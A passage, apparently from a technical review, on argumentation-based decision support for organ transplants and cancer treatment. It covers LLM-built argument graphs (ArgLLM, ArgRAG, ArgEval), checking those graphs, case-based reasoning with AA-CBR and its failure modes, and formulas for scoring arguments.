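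For a donor lung, ArgLLM could generate the point about COPD even if nobody had written a scheme for it. This flexibility is its main advantage over ProCLAIM. ArgLLM's main weakness is that the same LLM writes and scores the arguments. If the LLM has learned a false claim about a drug, it may write an argument based on that claim and then give the argument a high score.

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) takes its arguments from documents instead. It builds on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the results to an LLM. For each claim, the program retrieves five or ten passages and treats each one as an argument. The LLM labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the program deletes the irrelevant ones. In a second prompt, the program asks the LLM which of the remaining passages support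 or contradict one another, then adds each of these links in both directions. Every argument starts with a base score of 0.5.

Because each argument is a retrieved passage, the LLM can't make one up, and a reader can look up the original. The passage may still be wrong, though. Zhu and colleagues used two collections, and they chose one of them, a set of Reddit discussions, because it contained misleading material. A passage can also be highly relevant to a question and still answer it wrongly, and when they used the search program's relevance scores as base scores, this worked less well than starting every passage at 0.5.

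ArgRAG's links between passages allow one source to weaken another, which improved accuracy in the paper's tests. The links can also exaggerate agreement. If two passages repeat the same flawed study, each strengthens the other, even though both rest on one piece of evidence. Long passages cause a different problem, because ArgRAG treats each passage as a single argument and a long one may contain several, some of them contradictory.

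If the LLM labels every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG asks it to judge the claim without any documents, so no arguments support the verdict. This may be acceptable for checking a politician's claim, but a system for medical decisions would do better to report that it had found no evidence.

### Arguments mined once and reused

ArgLLM and ArgRAG both build a new graph for every claim, so a doctor who corrects one patient's graph may find the same mistake in the next patient's graph. ArgEval builds its graphs in advance and adapts them to each patient. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

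They started with four clinical guidelines from European, American and British organisations. After picking out the relevant pages by hand, they used software to divide these into 67 passages. An LLM then went through the passages and listed every treatment it found, grouping specific treatments under general ones and recording which passages mentioned each. It found 179. Dejl and colleagues kept the single treatments that appeared in at least three of the four guidelines, which left nine. Two of these were forms of radiotherapy: 60 Gy in 30 sessions and 40 Gy in 15 sessions. (The gray, or Gy, measures the dose of radiation that tissue absorbs.)

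For each treatment, the LLM received all the passages that mentioned it and wrote arguments for and against recommending it. Unlike in ArgLLM, the LLM could write any number of arguments on either side. It also described the patients each argument applied to. In some versions, the LLM followed an argument scheme that the team had developed with a medical expert. The right-hand column below shows the scheme applied to the longer course of radiotherapy.

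| Part of the scheme | General form | For 60 Gy in 30 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Main premise | Doctors should generally recommend a treatment that does more good than harm and compares well with the alternatives it excludes | The same |
| Second premise | The benefits outweigh the risks for this patient | The longer course will do this patient more good than harm |
| Third premise | The treatment is at least as good as the alternatives it excludes | The longer course is at least as good as 40 Gy in 15 sessions |
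| Critical question 1 | Is the patient free of contraindications? | Does anything about the patient rule out the longer course? |
| Critical question 2 | Does the evidence in the guidelines establish a net benefit for this patient? | Do the guidelines show that similar patients benefit from it? |
| Critical question 3 | Is there no better alternative that the treatment would exclude? | Would 40 Gy suit this patient better? |

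The third question matters most here. An argument for 60 Gy can be sound, and a doctor may still have good reason to prefer 40 Gy. ArgLLM prompts an LLM only for a reason for or against the claim, so the LLM might never compare the two doses.

The LLM next gave each argument a base score and translated the argument's description of suitable patients into a formal condition that a program can check. For example, one argument against surgery applied if the tumour involved an "eloquent" part of the brain (one that controls a function such as speech or movement) or if the patient's Karnofsky score was below 50. The Karnofsky score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a patient copes with daily life. While translating, the LLM also built a shared list of the facts that the conditions refer to, with a definition of each.

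All of this happens before the system receives a patient's case. When a case arrives, an LLM reads the description and fills in the facts on the shared list. An ordinary program then checks the conditions and removes every argument that doesn't apply, along with any arguments that support or attack it. The program uses the remaining graph, which is specific to that patient, to calculate a score for the treatment.

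The next table shows the removal step for three patients. Both arguments about 60 Gy come from the study, but the thresholds are illustrative.

| Argument about 60 Gy | Condition | Age 50, Karnofsky 90 | Age 75, Karnofsky 90 | Age 75, Karnofsky 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports: it suits patients in good general condition | Karnofsky 70 or above | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Attacks: 40 Gy is usually better for elderly patients | Age 70 or above | Remove | Keep | Keep |

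The middle patient is the difficult one because both arguments apply. In one such case in the study, four arguments for 60 Gy outweighed two against it, and ArgEval ranked the treatment too high. The arguments against it were correct that 40 Gy is the usual choice for elderly patients. The base scores were at fault, so Dejl and colleagues adjusted them in the general graph.

Reusing the graphs saves a lot of computing because, once they exist, the LLM only has to extract facts. Even the most computationally demanding version of ArgEval generated less than an eighth as much text as the least demanding version of ArgLLM that Dejl and colleagues adapted to the same task. More importantly for safety, an oncologist can read nine general graphs before anyone uses them, which isn't possible with graphs created only when a patient arrives. However, a bad argument in a general graph affects every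 patient who meets its condition. Dejl and colleagues think this explains why ArgEval's accuracy varied so much between versions.

### How mistakes appear in the graph

A correct calculation can still give a dangerous answer if the graph is wrong. Four kinds of mistake are especially important, and some are harder to see than others.

| Mistake | Example | Appearance in the graph | How someone might find it |
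|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reason | The LLM cites a drug interaction that doesn't exist | An extra argument that looks like any other | Look for it in the source documents |
| Missing reason | Nobody mentions that the patient is too frail for surgery | Nothing | Ask the critical questions again, or compare with an expert's list |
| Wrong relation | The system treats a warning about a drug as support for it | The right argument with the wrong link | Read each link as a sentence |
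| Misread patient fact | The system records a patient of 75 as 57 | An argument wrongly removed or kept | Compare the extracted facts with the patient's record |

Invented reasons are dangerous because they look like good ones. Freedman and colleagues describe a case where an LLM wrote a fallacious argument against a true claim and scored it at 0.9, high enough for ArgLLM to reject the claim. Giving the LLM source documents reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In ArgEval, the LLM reads the guidelines and writes the arguments in its own words, so it can still add something that no guideline contains. Recording the source passages for each treatment helps a reviewer check the arguments, but the reviewer still has to find the sentence that supports a particular argument.

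When a system omits a reason, its output doesn't show the omission. ArgLLM makes omissions more likely by prompting the LLM for only one attacker of each argument, so if a donor lung has both emphysema and an infection, the LLM may mention just one of them. ArgRAG misses whatever its search doesn't retrieve. ArgEval can miss an entire treatment, since a new therapy that appears in only two of the four guidelines would never get a graph. A missing objection makes a treatment look safer than it is, just as a hazard without a scheme does in ProCLAIM.

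Alfano and colleagues divide extracting arguments from text into four tasks: splitting the text into segments, classifying each segment, deciding which segments are related, and deciding whether each relation is an attack or a support. A mistake in the third task links an argument to the wrong target or leaves it unconnected, while a mistake in the fourth turns an objection into a recommendation.

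Linking an argument to the wrong target can do as much harm as choosing the wrong type of link. In the infected kidney case, the recipient's penicillin allergy was an objection to giving penicillin. If an LLM had recorded it as an objection to the transplant itself, proposing teicoplanin would have answered the worry about infection but not the allergy, and the system would have rejected a usable kidney. A reader who checked only the text would have missed the error, because each argument would have been true.

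Misread facts are a particular problem for ArgEval because it uses the facts to decide which arguments to remove. In the same case that exposed the radiotherapy scores, the general graph contained the right objections to surgery, but the LLM did not recognise that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The program therefore left them out and scored surgery too highly. This mistake was not visible in the patient's graph, which showed only the remaining arguments. Displaying the removed arguments next to it, each with the condition it did not meet, would make such mistakes much easier to notice.

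Some mistakes are harmless. When the LLM listed the treatments for glioblastoma, it put the drug lomustine in its own category instead of grouping it with similar drugs. This did not affect the recommendations, because ArgEval built a separate graph for lomustine anyway.

### Checking the graph before using it

Developers often ask a second LLM to look for mistakes. In *CAF-Gen*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) describe a system in which one LLM adds detail to an argument graph and another reviews the result and sends it back for revision. They found that the review loop improved the graphs. They later tested the reviewer's role in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* by comparing an LLM reviewer with an ordinary program that applies fixed checks.

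Bąba and Chudziak used 112 short texts for which people had already drawn up complete argument graphs of three to ten nodes each. They made 404 defective copies of these graphs, of four types, with one defect in each copy. The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, examined every defective graph and every original three times.

| Defect | Defective graphs | Found in at least one of three runs | Found in all three runs |
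|---|---|---|---|
| A required field is missing | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Two items have the same identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| A link points to something that doesn't exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Arguments support one another in a circle | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The program was certain to find all 404, and did, because its checks define what counts as a defect. The LLM found nearly all of them. They differed more on the 112 correct graphs, where the program accepted every one and the LLM objected to 11. The LLM also changed its verdict between runs on identical input for about 6% of the correct graphs. It took nearly three seconds per graph, while the program took about a millisecond.

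The LLM objected more often to graphs that contained exceptions, which are premises that block an argument. In one objection, it mistook a blocking premise for a supporting one. An LLM can also confuse attack and support when it writes a graph, so an LLM reviewer may repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. In a system like CAF-Gen, a false objection also sends a correct graph back to the first LLM, which may introduce errors when revising it.

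In a further experiment, Bąba and Chudziak asked the same LLM to add details to the graphs, including the name of the argument scheme that each argument followed. The LLM always kept to the fixed lists of permitted values they had given it for several other fields. For the scheme, they had only told it to use Walton's classification, and in 24 of the 112 graphs it entered at least one name that isn't a scheme. Neither checker could find this mistake, but a list of permitted schemes would let a program reject the invalid names. ProCLAIM's repository already contains such a list.

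Bąba and Chudziak conclude that each check should go to the cheapest method that can carry it out reliably, and propose this order:

1. A program checks every graph for missing fields, invalid values, duplicate identifiers, broken links, unconnected items and circles. It also confirms that the text of every statement occurs in the source. Any failure blocks the graph.
2. A second program translates the graph into a formal argumentation framework and computes which arguments to accept. It blocks a graph that it can't evaluate and flags one whose main claim doesn't survive.
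3. An LLM reviews only what programs can't decide, such as whether the graph matches the meaning of the text.
4. If the LLM is uncertain, several LLMs debate the point. Bąba and Chudziak restrict debate to uncertain cases because, in their earlier work, it added doubt to confident answers without making them more accurate.
5. A person decides whatever is still unresolved.

The order makes sense, but so far they have only compared the first check with an LLM reviewer. They have not yet built the second check or run the whole sequence. The results also come from one LLM and one collection of short texts, and an LLM may miss more circles in larger graphs.

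The second check would need changing for safety decisions. When a graph represents one author's essay, it is suspicious if the author's main claim loses. But a main claim such as "transplant this lung" may lose because the lung is dangerous, and the system should report that result as its verdict. The ban on circles doesn't suit every system either, since ArgRAG creates them by design when it links two passages in both directions.

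More importantly, none of the injected defects was a medical mistake. A graph can pass every structural check and still contain a made-up drug interaction. Matching each statement to its source would catch some made-up statements, but only if the system copies its arguments word for word, as ArgRAG does. ArgEval paraphrases, so someone has to judge whether its arguments mean the same as the guidelines. An LLM can be confidently wrong, so for a treatment that could kill, it would be unwise to leave that judgement to an LLM and consult a person only when it is unsure. An oncologist could instead review all the general graphs once, and again whenever the guidelines change. The facts extracted about each patient would still need checking, which a doctor could do by comparing a short list with the patient's record.

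## Using past cases as evidence

Guidelines describe what doctors should usually do, while records of past cases show what doctors did and sometimes how it turned out. Argument E in the smoker's lung example was the simplest kind of inference from such records: lungs from similar donors had worked, so this one probably would too. It didn't specify which donors count as similar or what to conclude when their outcomes differ. Čyras, Satoh and Toni proposed an answer to both questions in 2016 with *abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning* (AA-CBR), which turns every past case into an argument.

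### From a file of cases to a verdict

An AA-CBR case is a set of features and one of two outcomes. The designer picks one outcome as the default, which applies when the file holds nothing relevant, and the program treats it as an argument with no features. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, define the rest of the procedure. For yes-or-no features it has four steps:

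1. Find every pair of cases with opposite outcomes in which one case has all the features of the other and at least one more. The more specific case attacks the less specific one, because its extra features may explain why the outcome changed.
2. Keep only the closest attackers. A case does not attack another if a third case, with the same outcome as the would-be attacker, lies between them in specificity.
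3. Remove the irrelevant cases. A past case is irrelevant if it has any feature that the new case lacks.
4. Apply grounded semantics, the cautious rule that starts from unattacked arguments. If it accepts the default argument, the verdict is the default outcome. If not, the verdict is the opposite one.

In symbols, a case with features X and outcome *o* attacks a case with features Y and outcome *p* if *o* ≠ *p*, Y ⊊ X (X contains everything in Y and more), and the file has no case with outcome *o* whose features Z satisfy Y ⊊ Z ⊊ X.

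An invented file of lung donors shows the steps at work. The default is to accept the lung.

| Argument | Features | Outcome | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | Accept | Nothing |
| Case 1 | Smoker | Reject | Default |
| Case 2 | Smoker, no COPD | Accept | Case 1 |

A new donor smoked and had no COPD, so both past cases are relevant. Nothing attacks case 2, so it defeats case 1. This leaves the default with no surviving attacker, and the verdict is to accept. If the donor did have COPD, case 2 would be irrelevant, case 1 would stand and the verdict would be to reject. The same happens if nobody recorded whether the donor had COPD, because the program treats an unrecorded feature as absent.

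Now suppose doctors reject a lung from a smoker without COPD who was over 70. This becomes case 3, which attacks case 2.

| New donor | Verdict from cases 1 and 2 | Verdict after adding case 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker, no COPD | Accept | Accept |
| Smoker, no COPD, over 70 | Accept | Reject |
| Smoker, COPD | Reject | Reject |
| Non-smoker, no COPD, over 70 | Accept | Accept |

Case 3 reverses the verdict only for donors over 70 who also share its other two features. It is irrelevant to younger donors, and Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that irrelevant cases never affect a verdict. AA-CBR also doesn't generalise from case 3 to people who never smoked, such as the non-smoker over 70. A doctor might do so, suspecting that age was the real problem in case 3 and worrying about any lung that old.

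A second guarantee makes verdicts easier to check. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, 2024) calls a relevant case *nearest* if no other relevant case has all its features and more. If the file contains no contradictions and all the nearest cases have the same outcome, that outcome is the verdict. A surgeon who wants to know why the program rejected a lung can then start with those few records. Both guarantees concern agreement with the file, so they don't protect against bad decisions in it.

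### Verdicts that change as the file grows

The file supported accepting every smoker without COPD until case 3 was added. AA-CBR is therefore nonmonotonic. A system for medical decisions needs to be, because exceptions are common.

AA-CBR can also change its verdict without learning anything new. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove this with an abstract example, which can be adapted to donors. In the donor version, the file contains the original cases 1 and 2, a rejected donor with an infection, and an accepted donor whose infection was treatable. Two new donors, P and Q, both smoked, had no COPD and had an infection. Only Q's infection is known to be treatable. AA-CBR rejects P because of the infection and accepts Q because the file contains an exception for each of Q's problems.

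If P comes first and the hospital adds the rejection to the file, AA-CBR rejects Q as well. P's record has all the features of case 2 and the opposite outcome, so it attacks case 2 and leaves no case to counter the objection to smokers. But P's lung was rejected because of the infection, which is treatable in Q's case. The file stores outcomes without the reasons for them, so AA-CBR couldn't take this into account.

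The order in which patients arrive can therefore decide whether an organ is used. Paulino-Passos and Toni found the same effect in a set of 32 American court cases about trade secrets. They constructed two new cases, and AA-CBR decided the first for the plaintiff and the second for the defendant. Once the first case was added to the set with the outcome AA-CBR had predicted, AA-CBR decided the second for the plaintiff too. A lawyer could exploit this by getting the first case heard before the second.

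Their remedy is a *cumulative* version of AA-CBR. It works through the file from the least specific cases to the most specific, and adds a case to the graph only if the graph built so far would give the wrong verdict on it. P's rejection was predictable, so the program leaves P out and still accepts Q. A hospital that feeds a system's own verdicts back into its file should use this version, or those additions will gradually change the system's behaviour.

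### One wrong record

The cumulative version doesn't protect against mistakes in the records. Suppose a clerk entered case 3 as a rejection when the surgeons had used the lung and it had worked. The false record contradicts what the file would have predicted, so the cumulative version adds it, and both versions then reject every smoker over 70 without COPD.

Adding correct records does not fix the error. If fifty more donors with these three features are used successfully, the file merges their identical records into one case. That case and the false record attack each other, and grounded semantics accepts neither. The default is then undefended, so the verdict is still to reject. The cumulative version does no better, because it keeps whichever of the two records is surprising, which here is the clerk's mistake.

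If the default is to reject, a contradiction can have the opposite effect. Two smokers with identical features and different outcomes would make the ordinary version accept the next smoker's lung, even though no argument for accepting it survives. Paulino-Passos and Toni give a legal example in which the program returns a guilty verdict after rejecting every past case.

Contradictions are common when features are coarse, because people who differ in important ways look identical. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, measured how much this reduces accuracy on records of 6,172 American defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. They trained a decision tree and turned each of its tests, such as whether the person was 21 or younger, into a yes-or-no feature. They tried three ways of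 handling contradictory cases and averaged the accuracy of each over trees of different sizes.

| Treatment of contradictory cases | Ordinary AA-CBR | Cumulative AA-CBR |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 49.1% | 52.3% |
| Delete them | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| Keep the more common outcome | 64.1% | 63.9% |

Keeping contradictory cases reduced AA-CBR to roughly the accuracy of a coin toss. Resolving each contradiction in favour of the more common outcome worked best. With the best settings, the ordinary and cumulative versions of AA-CBR both reached about 66% accuracy, against 67% for the decision tree, and their graphs had over 90% fewer nodes than the trees. On 2,000 simulated applications for a welfare benefit, with the contradictions kept in, the cumulative version was 83% accurate and the ordinary version 99%.

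These figures cover only errors that a program can find by comparing records. If a case has a unique set of features, a wrong outcome contradicts no other record, and someone has to check the patient's notes to find it. This check matters most for the rarest combinations of features, where a single record can determine the verdict.

### ProCLAIM's past deliberations

Each past case in ProCLAIM contains the whole tree of arguments from an earlier deliberation, including the reasons that AA-CBR leaves out. In Tolchinsky and colleagues' design, the mediator uses the argument schemes as an index to retrieve deliberations in which people gave the same kinds of reasons for and against the action. The cases of two donors of the same age and blood group may therefore have little in common if the doctors argued about cancer in one and infection in the other.

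The mediator then compares the retrieved trees with the current one to find missing objections, such as the penicillin allergy in the infected kidney case. Outcomes of past cases also help when two arguments conflict. If earlier recipients who took teicoplanin stayed free of infection, the argument that the drug will protect this recipient becomes stronger.

After the transplant, the hospital adds the real outcome to the record. If the recipient develops the infection despite the antibiotic, that is evidence against the argument that the antibiotic would prevent it, and it can be used in the next deliberation about a similar donor. Under this scheme, donor P's rejection would count as a decision about an untreated infection and wouldn't affect the argument about smoking.

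The extra detail makes past cases harder to use. A graft can fail because of a surgical error unrelated to any argument in the tree, so someone has to judge which argument, if any, the failure refutes. Deliberations with closely matching trees will also be scarcer than donors with matching features, and one or two matches are weak grounds for changing an argument's strength.

### Learning which features matter

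AA-CBR treats all features as equally important, but doctors do not. Gould and colleagues let the user rank groups of features, and tested this on data from patients with brain tumours in the BrainWear study. They predicted whether a patient's next MRI scan would show that the disease had progressed, or whether the patient would have died by then. The features came from wrist-worn activity monitors and health questionnaires. Ordinary AA-CBR was right 72% of the time, the same as a decision tree. Ranking the activity data above the questionnaires raised this to 78%.

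More importantly for patients, the program detected 79% of progressing cases, up from 64%. But the results depend on how the program uses the ranking. Accuracy fell to 60% when Gould and colleagues simply merged the two groups into one ordering for ordinary AA-CBR.

Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, replaced the user's ranking with a learned one. In their Gradual AA-CBR, each training case is still an argument, but it supports cases with the same label as well as attacking those with a different one. A formula with adjustable weights sets the base scores and the strengths of the attacks and supports. Training changes the weights to reduce errors, as in a neural network. Each possible answer has its own argument, and the method chooses the answer whose argument has the highest final strength. This allows more than two outcomes. Features can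 also be measurements instead of yes-or-no answers.

| Dataset | Question | AA-CBR | Gradual AA-CBR | Simple neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Poisonous or edible? | 48% | 98% | 99% |
| Glioma | Low-grade or high-grade brain tumour? | 67% | 86% | 85% |
| Breast cancer | Malignant or benign? | Not tested | 95% | 98% |
| Iris | Which of three classes? | Not tested | 97% | 97% |

The gains over AA-CBR are large, but the neural network was a weak baseline. It had no hidden layers, so it only added up weighted features, and a person can read those weights directly. Accuracy is also not enough to judge a safety decision. An error rate of 2% on 7,874 test mushrooms means about 150 mistakes, and the potential harm depends heavily on how many of those were poisonous mushrooms labelled edible.

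Training Gradual AA-CBR often failed altogether. Training starts from random weights, and the method learned from 79% of the starting points tried on the iris data, 16% on breast cancer and 11% on glioma. The table gives the best results observed. A developer can keep restarting until training works, but Gould and Toni warn that the problem may prevent the method from handling data with many features.

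The learned version is also harder to interpret than it looks. In the invented file, case 2 attacks case 1 because that donor had no COPD, a reason a surgeon can dispute. Gradual AA-CBR instead gives each case a weighted sum of its features, and a case with a higher sum counts as an exception to cases with lower ones. The graph still shows real past cases, but the only reason one attacks another may be that its sum is larger.

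Medical images need a further step, because a scan doesn't come with a list of features. de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, used a neural network to pick out the objects in a picture and label their shape, size, colour and material. AA-CBR then classified the picture from these labels. They tested it on computer-generated scenes whose training pictures contained misleading patterns. In one class, for example, every large cube was grey in the training pictures but could be any colour in the test pictures. A system that had learned to look for grey would fail, much as a CT classifier might fail if it had learned the quirks of one scanner.

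On the version with three classes, the case-based system scored 76% on pictures that contained the trap and 75% on those that didn't, so it apparently did not rely on the trap. A rival system, NS-CL, which uses neural networks for both steps, dropped from 99% to 82%. NS-CL was still more accurate, and on a harder version with six classes it scored 91%, compared with 63% for the case-based system. A hospital would have to choose between the more accurate system and the one whose accuracy is more predictable when conditions change.

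To limit noise and keep the graph small, de Olim Gaul and colleagues grouped similar pictures and used the centre of each group as a case. The largest graph still used more than 900 cases. A group's centre is an average, so the case behind a verdict might not be a real past patient whom a doctor could look up.

### Cases that exist only as text

Hospital notes and court judgments are mostly prose, so features have to be extracted from them before any of these methods can use them. In *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text*, Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues did this with neural language models of the BERT family, which classify text. From compensation cases, the models extracted ten yes-or-no facts, including whether someone had suffered damage, whether the act had caused it and whether the act had broken a statutory duty. From applications for a welfare benefit, they extracted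 facts such as the applicant's age and distance from the hospital.

A separate program, ABALearn, takes the extracted facts and known outcomes of 1,000 cases and learns rules with exceptions. These rules, not the neural part, decide new cases. Unlike AA-CBR, the system no longer uses the past cases once it has learned the rules.

Most of the errors came from extraction. The pipeline did much worse with extracted facts than ABALearn did with the correct ones. When Vasileiadis and colleagues retrained the language model on legal text, extraction improved by 23% and the final verdicts by 33% on the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false positives. The complete pipeline beat classifiers without this retraining, but not those with it. Real documents would probably be harder, because an LLM wrote all the case descriptions from tables of facts.

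People can inspect the learned rules and find problems in them. One rule excerpted in the paper makes people liable for certain kinds of damage *unless* their act caused it, the reverse of what a lawyer would expect. Another exception has eight conditions. Vasileiadis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can be hard to follow and that mistakes in the extracted facts make them worse.

In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) list features only for the new case, instead of extracting them from every past case in advance. An LLM reads the description of each past case and judges whether the list covers everything in it. If it does, the LLM picks out the listed features that the past case has. Ordinary AA-CBR then computes the verdict. Hospitals might like this because each could keep its records private and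 return only the matching features.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested the method with two LLMs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on invented credit card applications with up to ten features, using ten past cases at a time. They counted an answer as correct if it matched what AA-CBR would have concluded from the true features. They compared the method with giving an LLM all the cases in a single prompt, with or without instructions to follow AA-CBR's steps. The figures below are for GPT-4o when the default was to reject the application.

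| Features in the new case | LLM with AA-CBR | Single prompt with instructions | Single prompt without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% | 64% | 54% |
| 8 | 74% | 52% | 46% |
| 10 | 98% | 28% | 18% |

The improvement with more features is partly due to the test's design. When a new case has all ten features, every past case is relevant, so the LLM has nothing to filter out. With six features, only about 6% of possible past cases are relevant, and the LLMs tended to include irrelevant ones. Both models are now old, and newer ones may filter better. But including an irrelevant case is a serious error in AA-CBR, because it may attack the case that should have decided the outcome. The risk would be greatest for a donor about whom little is known.

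### Organs that nobody transplanted

When surgeons refuse a donor lung, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem*. The decisions that a system is supposed to improve also determine which outcomes it can learn from. Judges face it too, because they can't find out whether a defendant kept in jail would have been safe to release.

Case 1 in the invented file, for example, records that doctors rejected a smoker's lung, not that the lung was bad. If they rejected it because the guidelines of the time excluded smokers, the case only repeats the guideline while looking like independent evidence. AA-CBR will then reject similar lungs, so no successful transplant will ever contradict case 1. Wrongly accepted lungs do come to light, because an unsafe lung is likely to fail after transplant and be added to the file as a reason to reject similar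 ones. Over time, AA-CBR will therefore tend to reject too many usable lungs.

Deleting the refused organs from the file would be worse. Suppose surgeons always refuse lungs with severe pneumonia. A file of completed transplants then contains no such lung, so nothing attacks the default of acceptance, and AA-CBR accepts the next lung with severe pneumonia. Changing the default to reject doesn't reliably prevent this. If the donor also smoked and had no COPD, a past successful transplant with just those two features would be relevant, and nothing in the file would count against it.

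Missing outcomes can make a success rate very uncertain. Suppose 100 smokers' lungs become available, and surgeons transplant 20, of which 18 work. The success rate is 90% for the transplanted lungs, but for all 100 it could be anything from 18%, if every refused lung would have failed, to 98%, if every one would have worked. Surgeons presumably chose the better lungs, so the true figure is probably below 90%, but we can't tell from the file how far below.

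The accuracy figures for mushrooms and tumours aren't relevant to this problem, because those datasets contain the right answer for every case. Several measures would help with organs.

The simplest approach is to record the decision and the result separately, so that each case shows whether the organ worked, failed or was never used. Only the first two outcomes are evidence about safety. A refusal can still enter the graph as an argument if it includes the doctors' reason and others can attack that reason.

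Differences between transplant units provide further evidence. If a strict unit and a lenient one receive similar offers, the lenient unit's results show what happens to some of the lungs that the strict unit refuses. To test a new system fairly, researchers can start with the lungs that the lenient unit transplanted and let the system reject the ones it rates riskiest until it accepts as few as the strict unit does. They then compare the failure rate of the remaining lungs with that of the lungs the strict unit transplanted. The comparison is misleading if the lenient unit has better surgeons or healthier patients, and it doesn't cover lungs that every unit refuses. ProCLAIM's rule of offering an organ to every unit with a suitable patient would produce more of these disagreements. Some surgeons departed from the old criteria and transplanted lungs from lighter smokers, which is the only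 reason doctors know that these lungs do about as well in the long run.

When everyone refuses a donor lung, hospitals can examine its tissue, or keep it working on a machine outside the body and measure how well it functions. These tests can show that the refusal was probably a mistake, but not how a recipient would have fared. Finding that out takes a clinical trial in which consenting patients receive lungs that surgeons would normally turn down. Such a trial would be ethical only for lungs about which doctors disagree, and for patients whose chances on the waiting list are poor enough to justify the risk.

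## Computing a verdict from the arguments

Once doctors, trained models and past cases have supplied the arguments, a semantics turns the graph into a verdict. Anyone can repeat the calculation. But researchers have proposed many semantics, and two of them can give opposite verdicts on the same organ, so whoever chooses the semantics makes part of the safety decision in advance.

### Accepting only what can be defended

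Grounded semantics uses only the attacks in a graph and ignores the supports. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, give the standard procedure:

1. Start with an empty set of accepted arguments.
2. Find every argument that the set defends. A set defends an argument if, for each of its attackers, the set contains something that attacks that attacker. An argument with no attackers needs no defence, so it always qualifies. The arguments found become the new set.
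3. Repeat step 2 until the set stops changing.

In symbols, E₀ = ∅ and Eₖ₊₁ = Γ(Eₖ), where Γ(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. An argument outside the final set is rejected if an accepted argument attacks it and undecided otherwise.

In the smoker's lung example, A was the argument for the transplant, B was the objection that the donor had smoked, and C was the reply that the donor had no COPD. C attacked B, with no attack in return. For a doctor who follows the old guidelines, B also attacks C, because those guidelines made smoking a sufficient reason to discard a lung whether or not the donor had COPD. The verdict then depends on the system's preference between B and C, which removes the less preferred argument's attack on the other.

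| Preference | Accepted after round 1 | Accepted after round 2 | Verdict on the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Undecided |
| C over B | C | C and A | Accept |
| B over C | B | B | Reject |

Without a preference, every argument has an attacker, so the first round accepts nothing and the procedure stops with every argument undecided. This is reasonable, since nothing in the graph favours either side. But a donor lung lasts only hours, so if nobody resolves the conflict in time, "undecided" has the same effect as "reject".

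Han and colleagues resolve such conflicts automatically in Qlt-Arg, a system for checking facts against retrieved documents. A model gives each document a credibility score, and when two documents contradict each other, the one with the higher score attacks the other, even if the gap is only 0.01. If the scores are equal, neither attacks, and grounded semantics can accept both. An LLM then makes the final judgement after seeing all the documents and the list of accepted ones, so it may notice the contradiction. In a system without that last step, it would be safer for tied documents to attack each other, because grounded semantics would then leave both undecided.

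### Three preferences that may disagree

The 2007 version of ProCLAIM combined the guidelines, the past cases and the participants' standing into one strength for each argument. The 2012 version by Tolchinsky, Modgil and colleagues keeps them apart, as three preference values. For the conflict between B and C, they might look like this:

| Source | What the value reflects | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
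| Guidelines | Which argument fits accepted practice | Strongly prefers B |
| Past cases | Which argument the results of similar transplants favour | Strongly prefers C |
| Experts | Which participant has the better standing on this question | Slightly prefers C |

If the three agree, the conflict is easy to resolve. If they disagree, ProCLAIM shows the disagreement to the people responsible instead of averaging the three values. Here the average would slightly favour C, and the system would recommend the transplant without revealing that the guidelines forbid it. Averaging also requires deciding how many successful transplants should outweigh one guideline, which nobody knows.

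The disagreement is useful because it gives a doctor two possible explanations to investigate. The guidelines may be out of date, or surgeons may have transplanted only the best lungs from smokers, which would make the past results look too good. Agreement between the three sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts learn from the guidelines, and past decisions often followed them.

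### Scoring arguments instead of accepting them

Most QBAF formulas calculate final strengths in two steps. They combine the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number, then use that number to move the base score up or down. If the graph has no cycles, a program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, whose final strengths equal their base scores, and works towards the root.

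ArgLLM and ArgEval both use a formula called DF-QuAD, short for *discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate*. Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, developed it to help people choose between options in structured debates. It combines the strengths x₁ to xₖ of the arguments on one side as follows:

F = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₖ)

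With no arguments on that side, F is 0. Let τ be the base score, S the combined support and T the combined attack. The final strength is then:

- τ + (1 − τ)(S − T) if support is at least as strong as attack
- τ − τ(T − S) if attack is stronger

The *quadratic energy* formula, which ArgRAG uses, adds strengths instead. It subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters' strengths to get E, and then calculates h = E² / (1 + E²). The final strength is:

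- τ + (1 − τ)h if E is zero or more
- τ − τh if E is negative

Suppose a proposal to use a lung has a base score of 0.5. Two arguments with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 support it, and one with a strength of 0.9 attacks it.

| Step | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Combined support | 1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.92 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
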